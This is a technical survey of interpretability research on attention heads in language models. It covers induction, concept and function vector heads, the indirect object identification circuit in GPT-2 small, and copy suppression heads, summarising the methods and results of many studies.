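The poetry head can match text approximately, but it copies tokens exactly. In translation, the output has to differ from the source too, since the model must attend to "chiens" and write "dogs". The translation may also differ in length, as with "pommes de terre" and "potatoes", which both take several tokens but not the same number.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. They built prompts in which random tokens come before a word or name of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeats the random tokens, followed by "w". In a corrupted version, the first half contains different random tokens, so the model has nothing to copy.

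The researchers took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the second "w", and patched it into the corrupted prompt. At that position the model is about to predict "w". They measured the effect one step later, on "ax":

concept copying score = average of [P(second token, with the patch) − P(second token, without it)]

If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token. Feucht and colleagues call heads with high scores concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the first random token.

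When Llama 2 7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". Earlier research suggests that models gather the meaning of a word split into several tokens at its last token, so a head would find it there.

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether concept heads copy any run of several tokens, by checking the second token of random sequences. The largest effects there were at least three times smaller than for real words and names. But all the effects are small. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, about ten times the effect of the next head. The case for two routes therefore depends on what happens when many heads are removed together.

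For that test, each prompt listed ten words and then began a second list, which the model had to continue with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The researchers mean-ablated the top heads of each kind. Llama 2 7B gave the clearest results:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
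| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by either route. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, although removing concept heads from OLMo also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, however, removing the token heads also made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other models. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where the word and the token are the same unit.

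Models asked to repeat a sentence began to paraphrase it when 32 token heads were removed. Llama 2 7B changed "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" to "I have caught myself many times borrowing", and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line list comprehension. This resembles a form of dyslexia in which people can access a word's meaning but not its spelling or sound, as with one patient who read "canary" as "parrot".

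The paraphrases are only a handful of examples. The researchers chose to remove 32 heads because removing more could stop the copying altogether. The other models' versions of the Python code weren't equivalent to the original, and Pythia's version of the sentence made a different claim, that the writer agreed with the comments.

Two further experiments support the idea that concept heads carry meaning. In the first, Feucht and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian. They then patched the outputs of the model's top concept heads into its run on a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child".

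The second study, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), used the heads' weights. It summed the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads and applied the result to the model's vectors for individual words. With these transformed vectors, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" was closest to "Beijing". Such arithmetic found the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The matrices of token heads worked better for spelling, as in "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing".

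### Heads that carry the task

To translate "chiens", a model also has to identify the task as translation and identify the target language. In a few-shot prompt, which gives several worked examples before a new question, this information has to come from the examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a small group of heads that carry it.

Todd and colleagues gave a model prompts made of example pairs, such as words and their antonyms, and recorded each head's average output for each task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. If inserting a head's average output into the model's run on the shuffled prompt made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task. Researchers call such heads function vector heads. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448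 heads, Todd and colleagues used the ten with the largest effects.

The sum of the ten average outputs is the function vector for that task. When Todd and colleagues added a task's function vector to the residual stream on prompts with no examples, GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The questions were ones GPT-J could answer when given examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like "The word 'x' means", adding it raised the rate at which GPT-J produced an antonym from 1.5% to 55%.

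On few-shot prompts these heads look much like induction heads, because they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. But some of them don't show an induction pattern on other repeated text.

Function vector heads and concept heads affect different parts of a translation. When Feucht and colleagues patched function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama 2 7B still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads changed the word but not the output language. The language didn't always switch, though. Patching function vector heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one didn't make the model answer in Italian.

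### Which heads in-context learning depends on

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads drive most in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function vector heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But the scores are related, since function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove some function vector heads. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function vector heads in place when they ablated induction heads, and kept the top 2% of induction heads in place when they ablated function vector heads.

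With this control, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still caused a large drop. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed with size. The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they use "in-context learning" for different abilities.

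The comparison favours function vector heads in one respect. Their score measures how much a head's output improves few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks to choose the heads and to test them, which prevents the scores from fitting particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage.

They also followed the heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads are polysemantic and perform both functions, but find this hard to reconcile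 with the damage caused by removing function vector heads that have low induction scores.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by training a model with a loss that gave little reward for induction. When a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the context, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The resulting 1-billion-parameter model had fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of an ordinary model. In a shorter training run, excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

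The model still learned tasks from examples. Over 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, it outscored the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. Function vector heads and concept heads also formed. Evidently, neither type requires a sudden, strong wave of induction heads, but weak induction heads remained and might have been enough to help them form.

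The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on whether a model duplicates or reuses its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two variants. The grown model starts with four layers and duplicates some of them during training, after which the copies train separately. The looped model passes its data through one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But removing larger shares of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

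Duplication may explain this greater reliance in the grown model. Kapl and colleagues traced the model's 12 strongest induction heads back through the duplications and found that ten descended from two heads, L2H9 and L2H10, which already had high induction scores before the model first grew.

### One name for several matching rules

Researchers now apply the name "induction head" to heads that match one token, two tokens, a vowel sound or a meaning, and that copy either a token or a whole word. As Feucht and colleagues note, Yang and colleagues (2025) call function vector heads "symbolic induction heads" because they treat these heads as performing induction over abstract variables.

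These rules lead to different predictions on the same text. After "gleam", a strictly literal head has nothing to copy, while the poetry head promotes a line break. After a one-token match, L5H5 attends to the next token and L5H1 mostly doesn't. The name alone doesn't specify what a head counts as a match or what it copies, and both are needed to make such predictions.

Some heads also follow more than one rule. In Llama 2 7B, L11H2 has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to the ends of long words, as concept induction heads do. L14H1 is the model's strongest concept induction head and also, by a large margin, its strongest function vector head.

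## Name mover heads: choosing which person to mention

When a text mentions two people, a model that copies names has to choose which one to copy. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", but a head that copied the most recent or most frequent name would produce "John".

Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2022, Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small performs it. To their knowledge, this was the most detailed attempt yet to trace a natural behaviour through a language model from input to output. They found 26 heads involved in the task, sorted them into seven classes, and gave the classes names that researchers still use, such as "name mover head".

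The model's score was its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

For ablation and patching, the researchers needed sentences with the same grammar but no correct answer, so they used three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". They worked backwards from the logits, using path patching to find the heads that mattered at each stage, though the circuit is easier to follow from input to output.

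### Detecting the repeated name

Three classes of head register that the second "John" is a repetition:

- **Duplicate-token heads** (mainly L0H1 and L3H0) attend from the second "John" to the first and write information about where the first one is.
- **Previous-token heads** (L2H2 and L4H11) attend from "went" to the first "John" and record at "went" that "John" came before it.
- **Induction heads** (mainly L5H5 and L6H9) use that record to attend from the second "John" to "went".

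Wang and colleagues found the duplicate-token and induction heads by path patching into the values of the next stage's heads, and distinguished the two classes by where the heads attend. They found the previous-token heads by path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went".

They then tested the labels on repeated sequences of random tokens. L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. L5H5 and L6H9 had two of the five highest induction scores, and both raised the logit of the correct next token. Kissane and colleagues later linked L5H5 to single-token matches. The sentence about John allows only that kind of match, because "John" follows "and" the first time and a comma the second.

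An induction head normally raises the logit of the token it attends to. Here that token is "went", which doesn't help choose between two names. The circuit instead uses the head's output as a pointer to the first "John". "Induction head" is an accurate label for L5H5, but you couldn't predict this use from the label, and Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the circuit does it.

### Passing the information on

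The second stage has four S-inhibition heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, so named because they reduce the name movers' attention to the subject (S), "John". They act at the final "to", where they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and their output changes the queries of the name movers in later layers. When Wang and colleagues patched this route with outputs from the three-name sentences, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

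The S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. To separate them, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing every name with a random one, while keeping the pattern of repetition, leaves only the position correct. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", leaves the name correct but reverses the position. The logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried:

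logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

The position information comes from the first stage. Reversing it in the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name in those earlier heads had less than 8%. The name information probably comes directly from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend to it.

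### Copying the remaining name

The three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, also act at the final "to". They attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and raise its logit. Path patching identified them as the heads that most raise the logit difference directly.

Wang and colleagues supported the label with two more tests. Across 500 examples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also calculated what each head's output would be if it attended entirely to one name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens a name mover promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head. This test uses only the OV circuit, so it doesn't depend on the head attending to the right name.

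Two other late heads lower the correct name's logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that one of them, L10H7, suppresses copying in ordinary text generally. The last class, backup name movers, takes over when researchers ablate the three main name movers.

### Testing the whole circuit

A plausible account of each head could still leave out much of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the circuit as a whole. They wrote F(M) for the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) for the average when they kept only the circuit's heads, each at the position where it plays its part, and mean-ablated the rest. They set three requirements:

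- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be some K for which removing v as well as K makes a clear difference.

The circuit did well on faithfulness. Its logit difference fell short of the model's by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the original 3.56.

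Completeness is harder to satisfy. If a model contains two parallel circuits that each do the whole job, an account of only one would be faithful. But removing that circuit from both the account and the model would leave the account empty and the model still working. With 26 heads there are too many sets to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Removing random sets, or one class at a time, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when they searched for the sets that made the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

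In the minimality test, every head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value, though some barely exceeded that. For example, removing L7H3 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 0.43 to 0.24.

A simpler circuit, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. It would be the better explanation by faithfulness alone, but it failed the completeness test when the researchers removed whole classes of heads.

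The circuit also contains no MLPs, because Wang and colleagues left all of them active. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The 26 heads explain how information moves between positions, but they can't do the task without MLPs.

### Labels from one kind of sentence

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, all variants of one sentence pattern. The first clause mentions two people, and the second names one of them again as the person who gives or says something to the other. In every prompt, the subject of the second clause is also the repeated name and the wrong answer, so we can't tell from the prompts alone which of these three properties an S-inhibition head responds to.

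To separate the effect of being the subject from the effect of being repeated, the researchers repeated the other name too. In one example, John and Mary visit a store, an added sentence says that Mary had a good day, and then John hands over a bottle of milk. The correct answer is still "Mary", but the average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead slightly improved performance. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", so they seem to respond at least partly to repetition. The "S" in their name, for "subject", fits the original templates, where the repeated name is always the subject, but is less accurate as a description of the heads.

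The term "name mover" may be too narrow. On repeated random tokens, most of the name movers and their backups also raised the logit of the correct next token, which was hardly ever a name. This couldn't have shown up on the original prompts, where the correct next token was always a name.

The labels don't fully fit other models either. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads with a large direct effect on the answer, but some of them attended to neither person's name.

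Despite these limits, the task became a standard benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small sometimes fails. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, which is well below 99.3%, probably because the correct name has to score higher than every other token, not just the other person's name. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit on request, but it says the S-inhibition heads lower John's logit directly instead of redirecting attention.

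### Finding the same connections in the weights

One way to escape the templates is to use no prompts at all. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared the directions that one head can write with the directions that a later head can read. In GPT-2 small, each set of directions forms a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Their measure adds up the overlap:

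PK = Σ cos² θ_i, for i from 1 to 64

The θ_i are the angles between the two subspaces, ordered from the closest pair of directions to the furthest. PK is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random subspaces of this size would score about 5.3.

Some of the highest scores were for links from the S-inhibition head L8H10 to the queries of the name mover L9H6 and two backup name movers, as expected from the 2022 circuit. The templates can't have produced these links. But the scores show only that one head could affect another, not what information passes between them or when.

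Yamagiwa and colleagues also found many more previous-token and induction heads than the circuit contains. Wang and colleagues listed only heads that mattered for their task, so the two results don't conflict, but their list is a poor guide to how common each type is.

### Splitting the heads into smaller parts

To find out what passes between these heads, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, broke the weights themselves into parts. They approximated the output of each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

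W x ≈ Σ g_c · (v_c · x) · u_c

Component c reads how far the input x points along the direction v_c and writes a matching amount of u_c. The gate g_c is 1 when the component is active and 0 otherwise. The method learns the components together with a set of features in the residual stream, and each feature controls one gate. Cao and colleagues split the 72 main matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each, with about 32 active per token, and traced the ones that mattered for the Mary and John sentence:

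| Head | Label from 2022 | Components that affect where it attends | Components in its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | "John", on both the query and key sides | Repeated names and tokens |
| L4H11 | Previous token | Tokens after a name (query), names (key), and some active on almost every token | "Follows a name", "follows a name like John, James or Joan" |
| L5H5 | Induction | Names (query), tokens after a name (key) | Repeated sequences |
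| L8H6 | S-inhibition | Prepositions (query), names and pronouns, especially repeated ones (key) | Male pronouns, female pronouns, "next token is a name" |
| L9H6 | Name mover | Prepositions and verbs linked to a person (query), names (key) | More likely: female names. Less likely: male names |

The output components of L3H0 and L5H5 were among those heads' strongest inputs to L8H6, so the decomposition recovers the connections between the first two stages. When Cao and colleagues deleted L5H5's listed query and key components from the weights, the head lost its induction pattern. Similar edits sharply reduced L8H6's attention to the second "John". These edits are direct evidence about where the heads attend. The evidence for the output components is weaker because it comes mainly from gradient-based estimates and from the tokens on which each component is active, with separate tests for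 a few.

The split is also incomplete. L9H6's output makes female names more likely and male names less likely, which is enough to choose Mary over John but not Mary over Anna. Yet when L9H6 attends to a name, it nearly always promotes that particular name, so its output must carry more information than gender. Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary". Similarly, "and" follows a name just as "went" does, and the components listed for L5H5 don't explain why the head picks "went". The researchers suggest that a finer decomposition might find the missing parts.

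### How the behaviour develops in training

The 2022 circuit describes a fully trained model. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the task through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. As expected, the models started close to chance at choosing between the two names, but they then got worse. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia 160M chose the correct name 31.7% of the time, with an average logit difference of −0.753. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily throughout this period.

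The dip appeared in all nine additional 160M runs that the researchers checked, and it persisted with new names, new templates and hand-written sentences. But it concerns only the model's preference between the two names. At the low point, the model's top prediction was neither name on 98.67% of prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin suspected that some heads were already copying the repeated name. On one set of prompts, they replaced the output of one head at a time and kept the heads whose replacement shifted the model's output toward the correct name. This left 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M. They fixed this list before testing it on prompts with different names and templates.

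The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts without a repeated name. An output from a single other prompt could have carried that prompt's name, which would compete with "John" and make the result misleading. The logit difference rose by 0.804 in Pythia 160M, 0.285 in Pythia 410M and 0.381 in Pythia 1B. In the 160M model, none of 200 comparison sets of similar heads from the same layers came close to this effect.

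The harm these heads did doesn't by itself show that they copied a name, so the researchers tested for copying directly. They replaced only the value vectors that the heads read at the first "John" with vectors from a prompt that had another name there. They left the second "John" in place. In Pythia 160M, the logit of "John" fell by 2.025 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.257. The larger models showed the same pattern with smaller changes. The heads' output follows whichever name they read, which is good reason to call them copying heads.

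Suppression of the repeated name comes later. In each finished model, Dahiya and Blondin picked the head whose replacement most reduced the model's preference for the correct answer, then examined that head at earlier points in training. In Pythia 160M, the head is L8H9. At the low point, less than 1% of its attention from the final token went to the second "John". A thousand steps later the share was 85%, and by the end of training it was 93%.

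They then copied the finished head's weights into the same head of the model at its low point and changed nothing else:

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Accuracy at the low point | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Logit difference at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
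| Logit difference after the transplant | 0.849 | 1.876 | 0.984 |
| Share of the eventual improvement recovered | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Share recovered by transplanting eight random heads | −4.7% | 10.7% | 5.9% |

Transplanting only the suppressing head's weights reversed the preference in all three models. Multiplying the untrained head's output by 16 did not, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just a stronger version of its old one. This head is only part of the mechanism. In Pythia 410M, also transplanting the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name raised the recovery from 67.9% to 88.1%. When the researchers replaced the suppressing head's output in the fully trained models, accuracy stayed between 78% and 99%.

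Similar reversals occurred in two separately trained GPT-2 models and in OLMo 1B, although the researchers didn't establish the same copying mechanism there. The main suppressing head was L10H10 in one GPT-2 model and L10H7 in the other. A label given to a head by its layer and number therefore applies to only one trained model, even when another has the same architecture.

It may also apply to only part of training, because the copying heads that did harm at Pythia 160M's low point later became helpful. The suppressing heads also don't fit the 2022 classes exactly. They attend from the final token to the second "John", as S-inhibition heads do, but their output also points towards lowering John's logit directly.

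## Heads that suppress copying

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, make the model less likely to predict the right answer, "Mary", in the sentence about Mary and John. Judged on that task alone, L10H7 looks like a defect that training failed to remove.

McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. On this text, the head has one main role, which they call copy suppression, and it improves the model's predictions on average.

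### Three steps

Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love", because "love" is the current prediction.
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love".

These steps raise the probability of "war" only indirectly. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so lowering one token's probability raises the others. Suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 0.5 and "war" 0.2 before the head acts. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, "love" falls to about 0.27 and "war" rises to about 0.29, enough to overtake it.

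L10H7 matches the model's current prediction for the next token, whereas an induction head matches the current token. Earlier layers have written this prediction into the residual stream at "and", so L10H7's use of it is a case of Q-composition.

To see whether real text fits this description, McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated the head and looked for the places where this raised the loss most. They sampled from the top 5% of these, which account for half of the head's total benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

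- Before the head acted, the model's ten most likely next tokens included one from the context.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three criteria. In one of them, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head makes a third "Adobe" less likely to come next, which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

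These are the cases where the head helps most, so they can't show what it does elsewhere. Across OpenWebText, the head worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them. That isn't unusual, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens.

### What the weights show

The next two tests use the head's weights instead of selected passages. Most of L10H7's effect on the loss comes from what it adds directly to the logits, so the researchers could study its two circuits as tables of tokens:

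OV table = E W_V W_O U

QK table = Uᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ

U is the unembedding matrix. E holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, taken from the output of the first MLP layer. That output represents the token better at this depth than the original embedding does.

Each row of the OV table lists how every logit changes when the head attends to one particular token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the entry for that token should be among the lowest in the row. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token's entry is among the ten lowest in its row. On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

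Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Seeing "the" once doesn't make another "the" more likely, so there may be little copying of these words to suppress.

Each row of the QK table represents a predicted token and scores every token the head could attend to. In 95.72% of rows, the highest-scoring token is the predicted token itself. For example, if the model predicts "love", the head attends more readily to "love" than to any other word.

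GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so the head might produce this result simply by matching identical tokens, as a duplicate-token head does. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing the predicted token on the query side with the vector for a token present in the text. The matches became much weaker, whereas for L3H0, a duplicate-token head, they became stronger.

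### How much of the head the description covers

A head could pass all these tests and still spend much of its effort on something else. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. Their ablation has two parts:

- **On the OV side**, they split the head's output into the contributions from each token it attends to. From the contribution of "love", they kept only the part that lowers the logit of "love".
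- **On the QK side**, they kept contributions only from the 5% of context tokens that the model, at that point, thought most likely to come next. They replaced the rest with averages.

They compared predictions using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

Here p is the intact model's prediction and q is the prediction after the ablation. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then:

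effect explained = 1 − D_CS / D_MA

D_CS is the average divergence from the model's original predictions when only copy suppression remains, and D_MA is the average when the researchers mean-ablate the head's whole direct effect. If D_MA were 0.100 and D_CS were 0.023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's direct effect.

With both restrictions, copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect. The figure is 81.1% with only the OV restriction and 95.2% with only the QK restriction, so most of the loss comes from the OV restriction, which reduces each contribution to a single direction. In the 1% of cases where removing the head matters most, copy suppression explains 88.1%.

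Heads that do something else can also score well above zero, though. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many also kept more than half of their effect. L10H7 had the highest score, at 76.9%, but any late head would probably get part of that score.

The figure also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect on the average change in loss, but gains and losses can cancel out in an average. The share falls to 45% when every change counts regardless of its direction.

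### What remains unexplained

Some of the other 23.1% may be a looser form of copy suppression rather than a second function. In 42% of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't first. In 90% of these, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one. For example, when the head attends to "prisons", it suppresses "prison" most. Keeping only the exact token's direction discards some of this related suppression.

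The head may also do other things. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) looked for 20 relations in heads' OV circuits, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. They found additional functions in all the previously named heads they examined, including GPT-2 small's negative name movers. Their threshold is low, since a head counts as performing a relation if it does so for 15% of the word pairs.

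The description also doesn't predict when the head will act, or how strongly. The 76.9% was measured using the head's real attention weights for the tokens the ablation retains. When McDougall and colleagues instead computed the attention from the model's current predictions alone, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect. Adding related words and a fitted adjustment for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%.

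The QK table has a similar weakness because its inputs are idealised. It pairs a pure prediction of one token with a pure representation of another, but the real residual stream also contains a lot of other information. In cases where the head was most useful, its attention to the two most attended tokens averaged 0.21. Replacing the real keys with idealised ones lowered that attention by a median of 0.09. Attention also depends on something in the query besides the predicted token's direction, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

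### One head under several names

Copy suppression explains why L10H7 makes "Mary" less likely. The name movers predict "Mary", so the head attends to "Mary" and suppresses it, but not enough to change the answer. When McDougall and colleagues replaced what the head receives from the name movers with values from sentences naming three different people, its preference for attending to "Mary" over "John" almost disappeared. In these prompts the right answer is always a name that the model should copy, so a head that suppresses copying always makes that answer less likely.

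Olsson and colleagues had seen the same behaviour on repeated random tokens, in heads that attend where an induction head would but lower the logit of the token there instead of raising it. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads and suspected that they were copy suppressors responding to the induction heads' predictions. They scored heads from several model families on both the random sequences and the naming task. Among heads that suppressed the right answer in both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 had the highest score on each.

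Ortu and colleagues (2024) gave L10H7 and L11H10 another name, factual recall heads. The study's prompts make a false claim, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then begin the same sentence again. GPT-2 usually completes it with the false word, but it gives the true answer more often when the two heads attend more strongly to that word.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result. Multiplying the attention by ten raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. They then put the true answer in the first sentence instead. If the heads recalled facts, strengthening them should not have lowered accuracy, but GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 70%. The heads therefore suppress a repeated answer whether it is true or false.

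Much of even the original improvement came from copying. In 62% of the prompts, the subject contained the true answer, as in a question about who makes the Toyota Corolla. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 answered 71% of these correctly, compared with 23% of the rest. Once the false word was suppressed, the model could often copy the right one from elsewhere in the prompt. Similarly, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that on prompts about countries, these two heads mainly suppress the name of the country already mentioned.

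Of the four names, only "copy suppression" lets a reader predict what L10H7 does after "love and". "Negative name mover" and "anti-induction head" were accurate for the prompts they were based on, and "factual recall head" at least matched the change in the answers. "Copy suppression" also comes with an estimate of how much of the head's behavior it explains, which is rare. McDougall and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had explained the main role of any component of a large language model across its whole training distribution.

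### Suppression in other models

Such heads can affect a task differently in different models. In GPT-2 medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) identifies L19H1 as a "negative mover head", but this head helps the model answer correctly because it lowers the score of the repeated name, "John". The suppressing heads that Dahiya and Blondin traced in Pythia also help in this way. Their experiments covered only narrow tasks, so they don't show whether those heads suppress copying in ordinary text.

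The Pythia results do bear on why suppression develops. McDougall and colleagues had proposed three possible reasons:

- The heads may keep the model from becoming overconfident.
- They may correct earlier heads that copy too readily.
- They may cancel a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises when the embedding and unembedding share a matrix.

The third explanation can't fully account for these heads, because Pythia uses separate matrices and still has them. The second predicts that suppression appears alongside copying or after it, and in Pythia it appeared after. But Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also have caused this order.

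Copy suppression seems to be spread more thinly in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppressors in Llama 2 7B and 13B, but their direct effects on the logits were much smaller than in GPT-2 small. Some of these heads suppressed copying in ordinary text but not on repeated random tokens. The researchers have no detailed account of how these heads work, and the newer studies of larger models don't repeat the 76.9% measurement.

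Heads in larger models may also specialise by subject. Campregher and colleagues found that head L24H5 in Pythia 6.9B favours the false answer given in the prompt when the answer is a place, but favours the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search for the most influential heads would miss it.

A related kind of suppression occurs when a question contains a negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Gemma 3 12B that help suppress the answer the model would otherwise have given. Restoring their outputs to their values without the negation shifted the balance back towards that answer by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. For L31H13, restoring only what the head reads from the answer's tokens made that answer about 14% more likely. This resembles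 step 3 of copy suppression, but the experiment doesn't test whether an earlier prediction of the answer triggers the head.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) also uses the term "copy suppression" for a head that can't be responding to the copying head's prediction. In the small model it describes, the two heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output. It attends to the same tokens as the copying head and lowers their logits.

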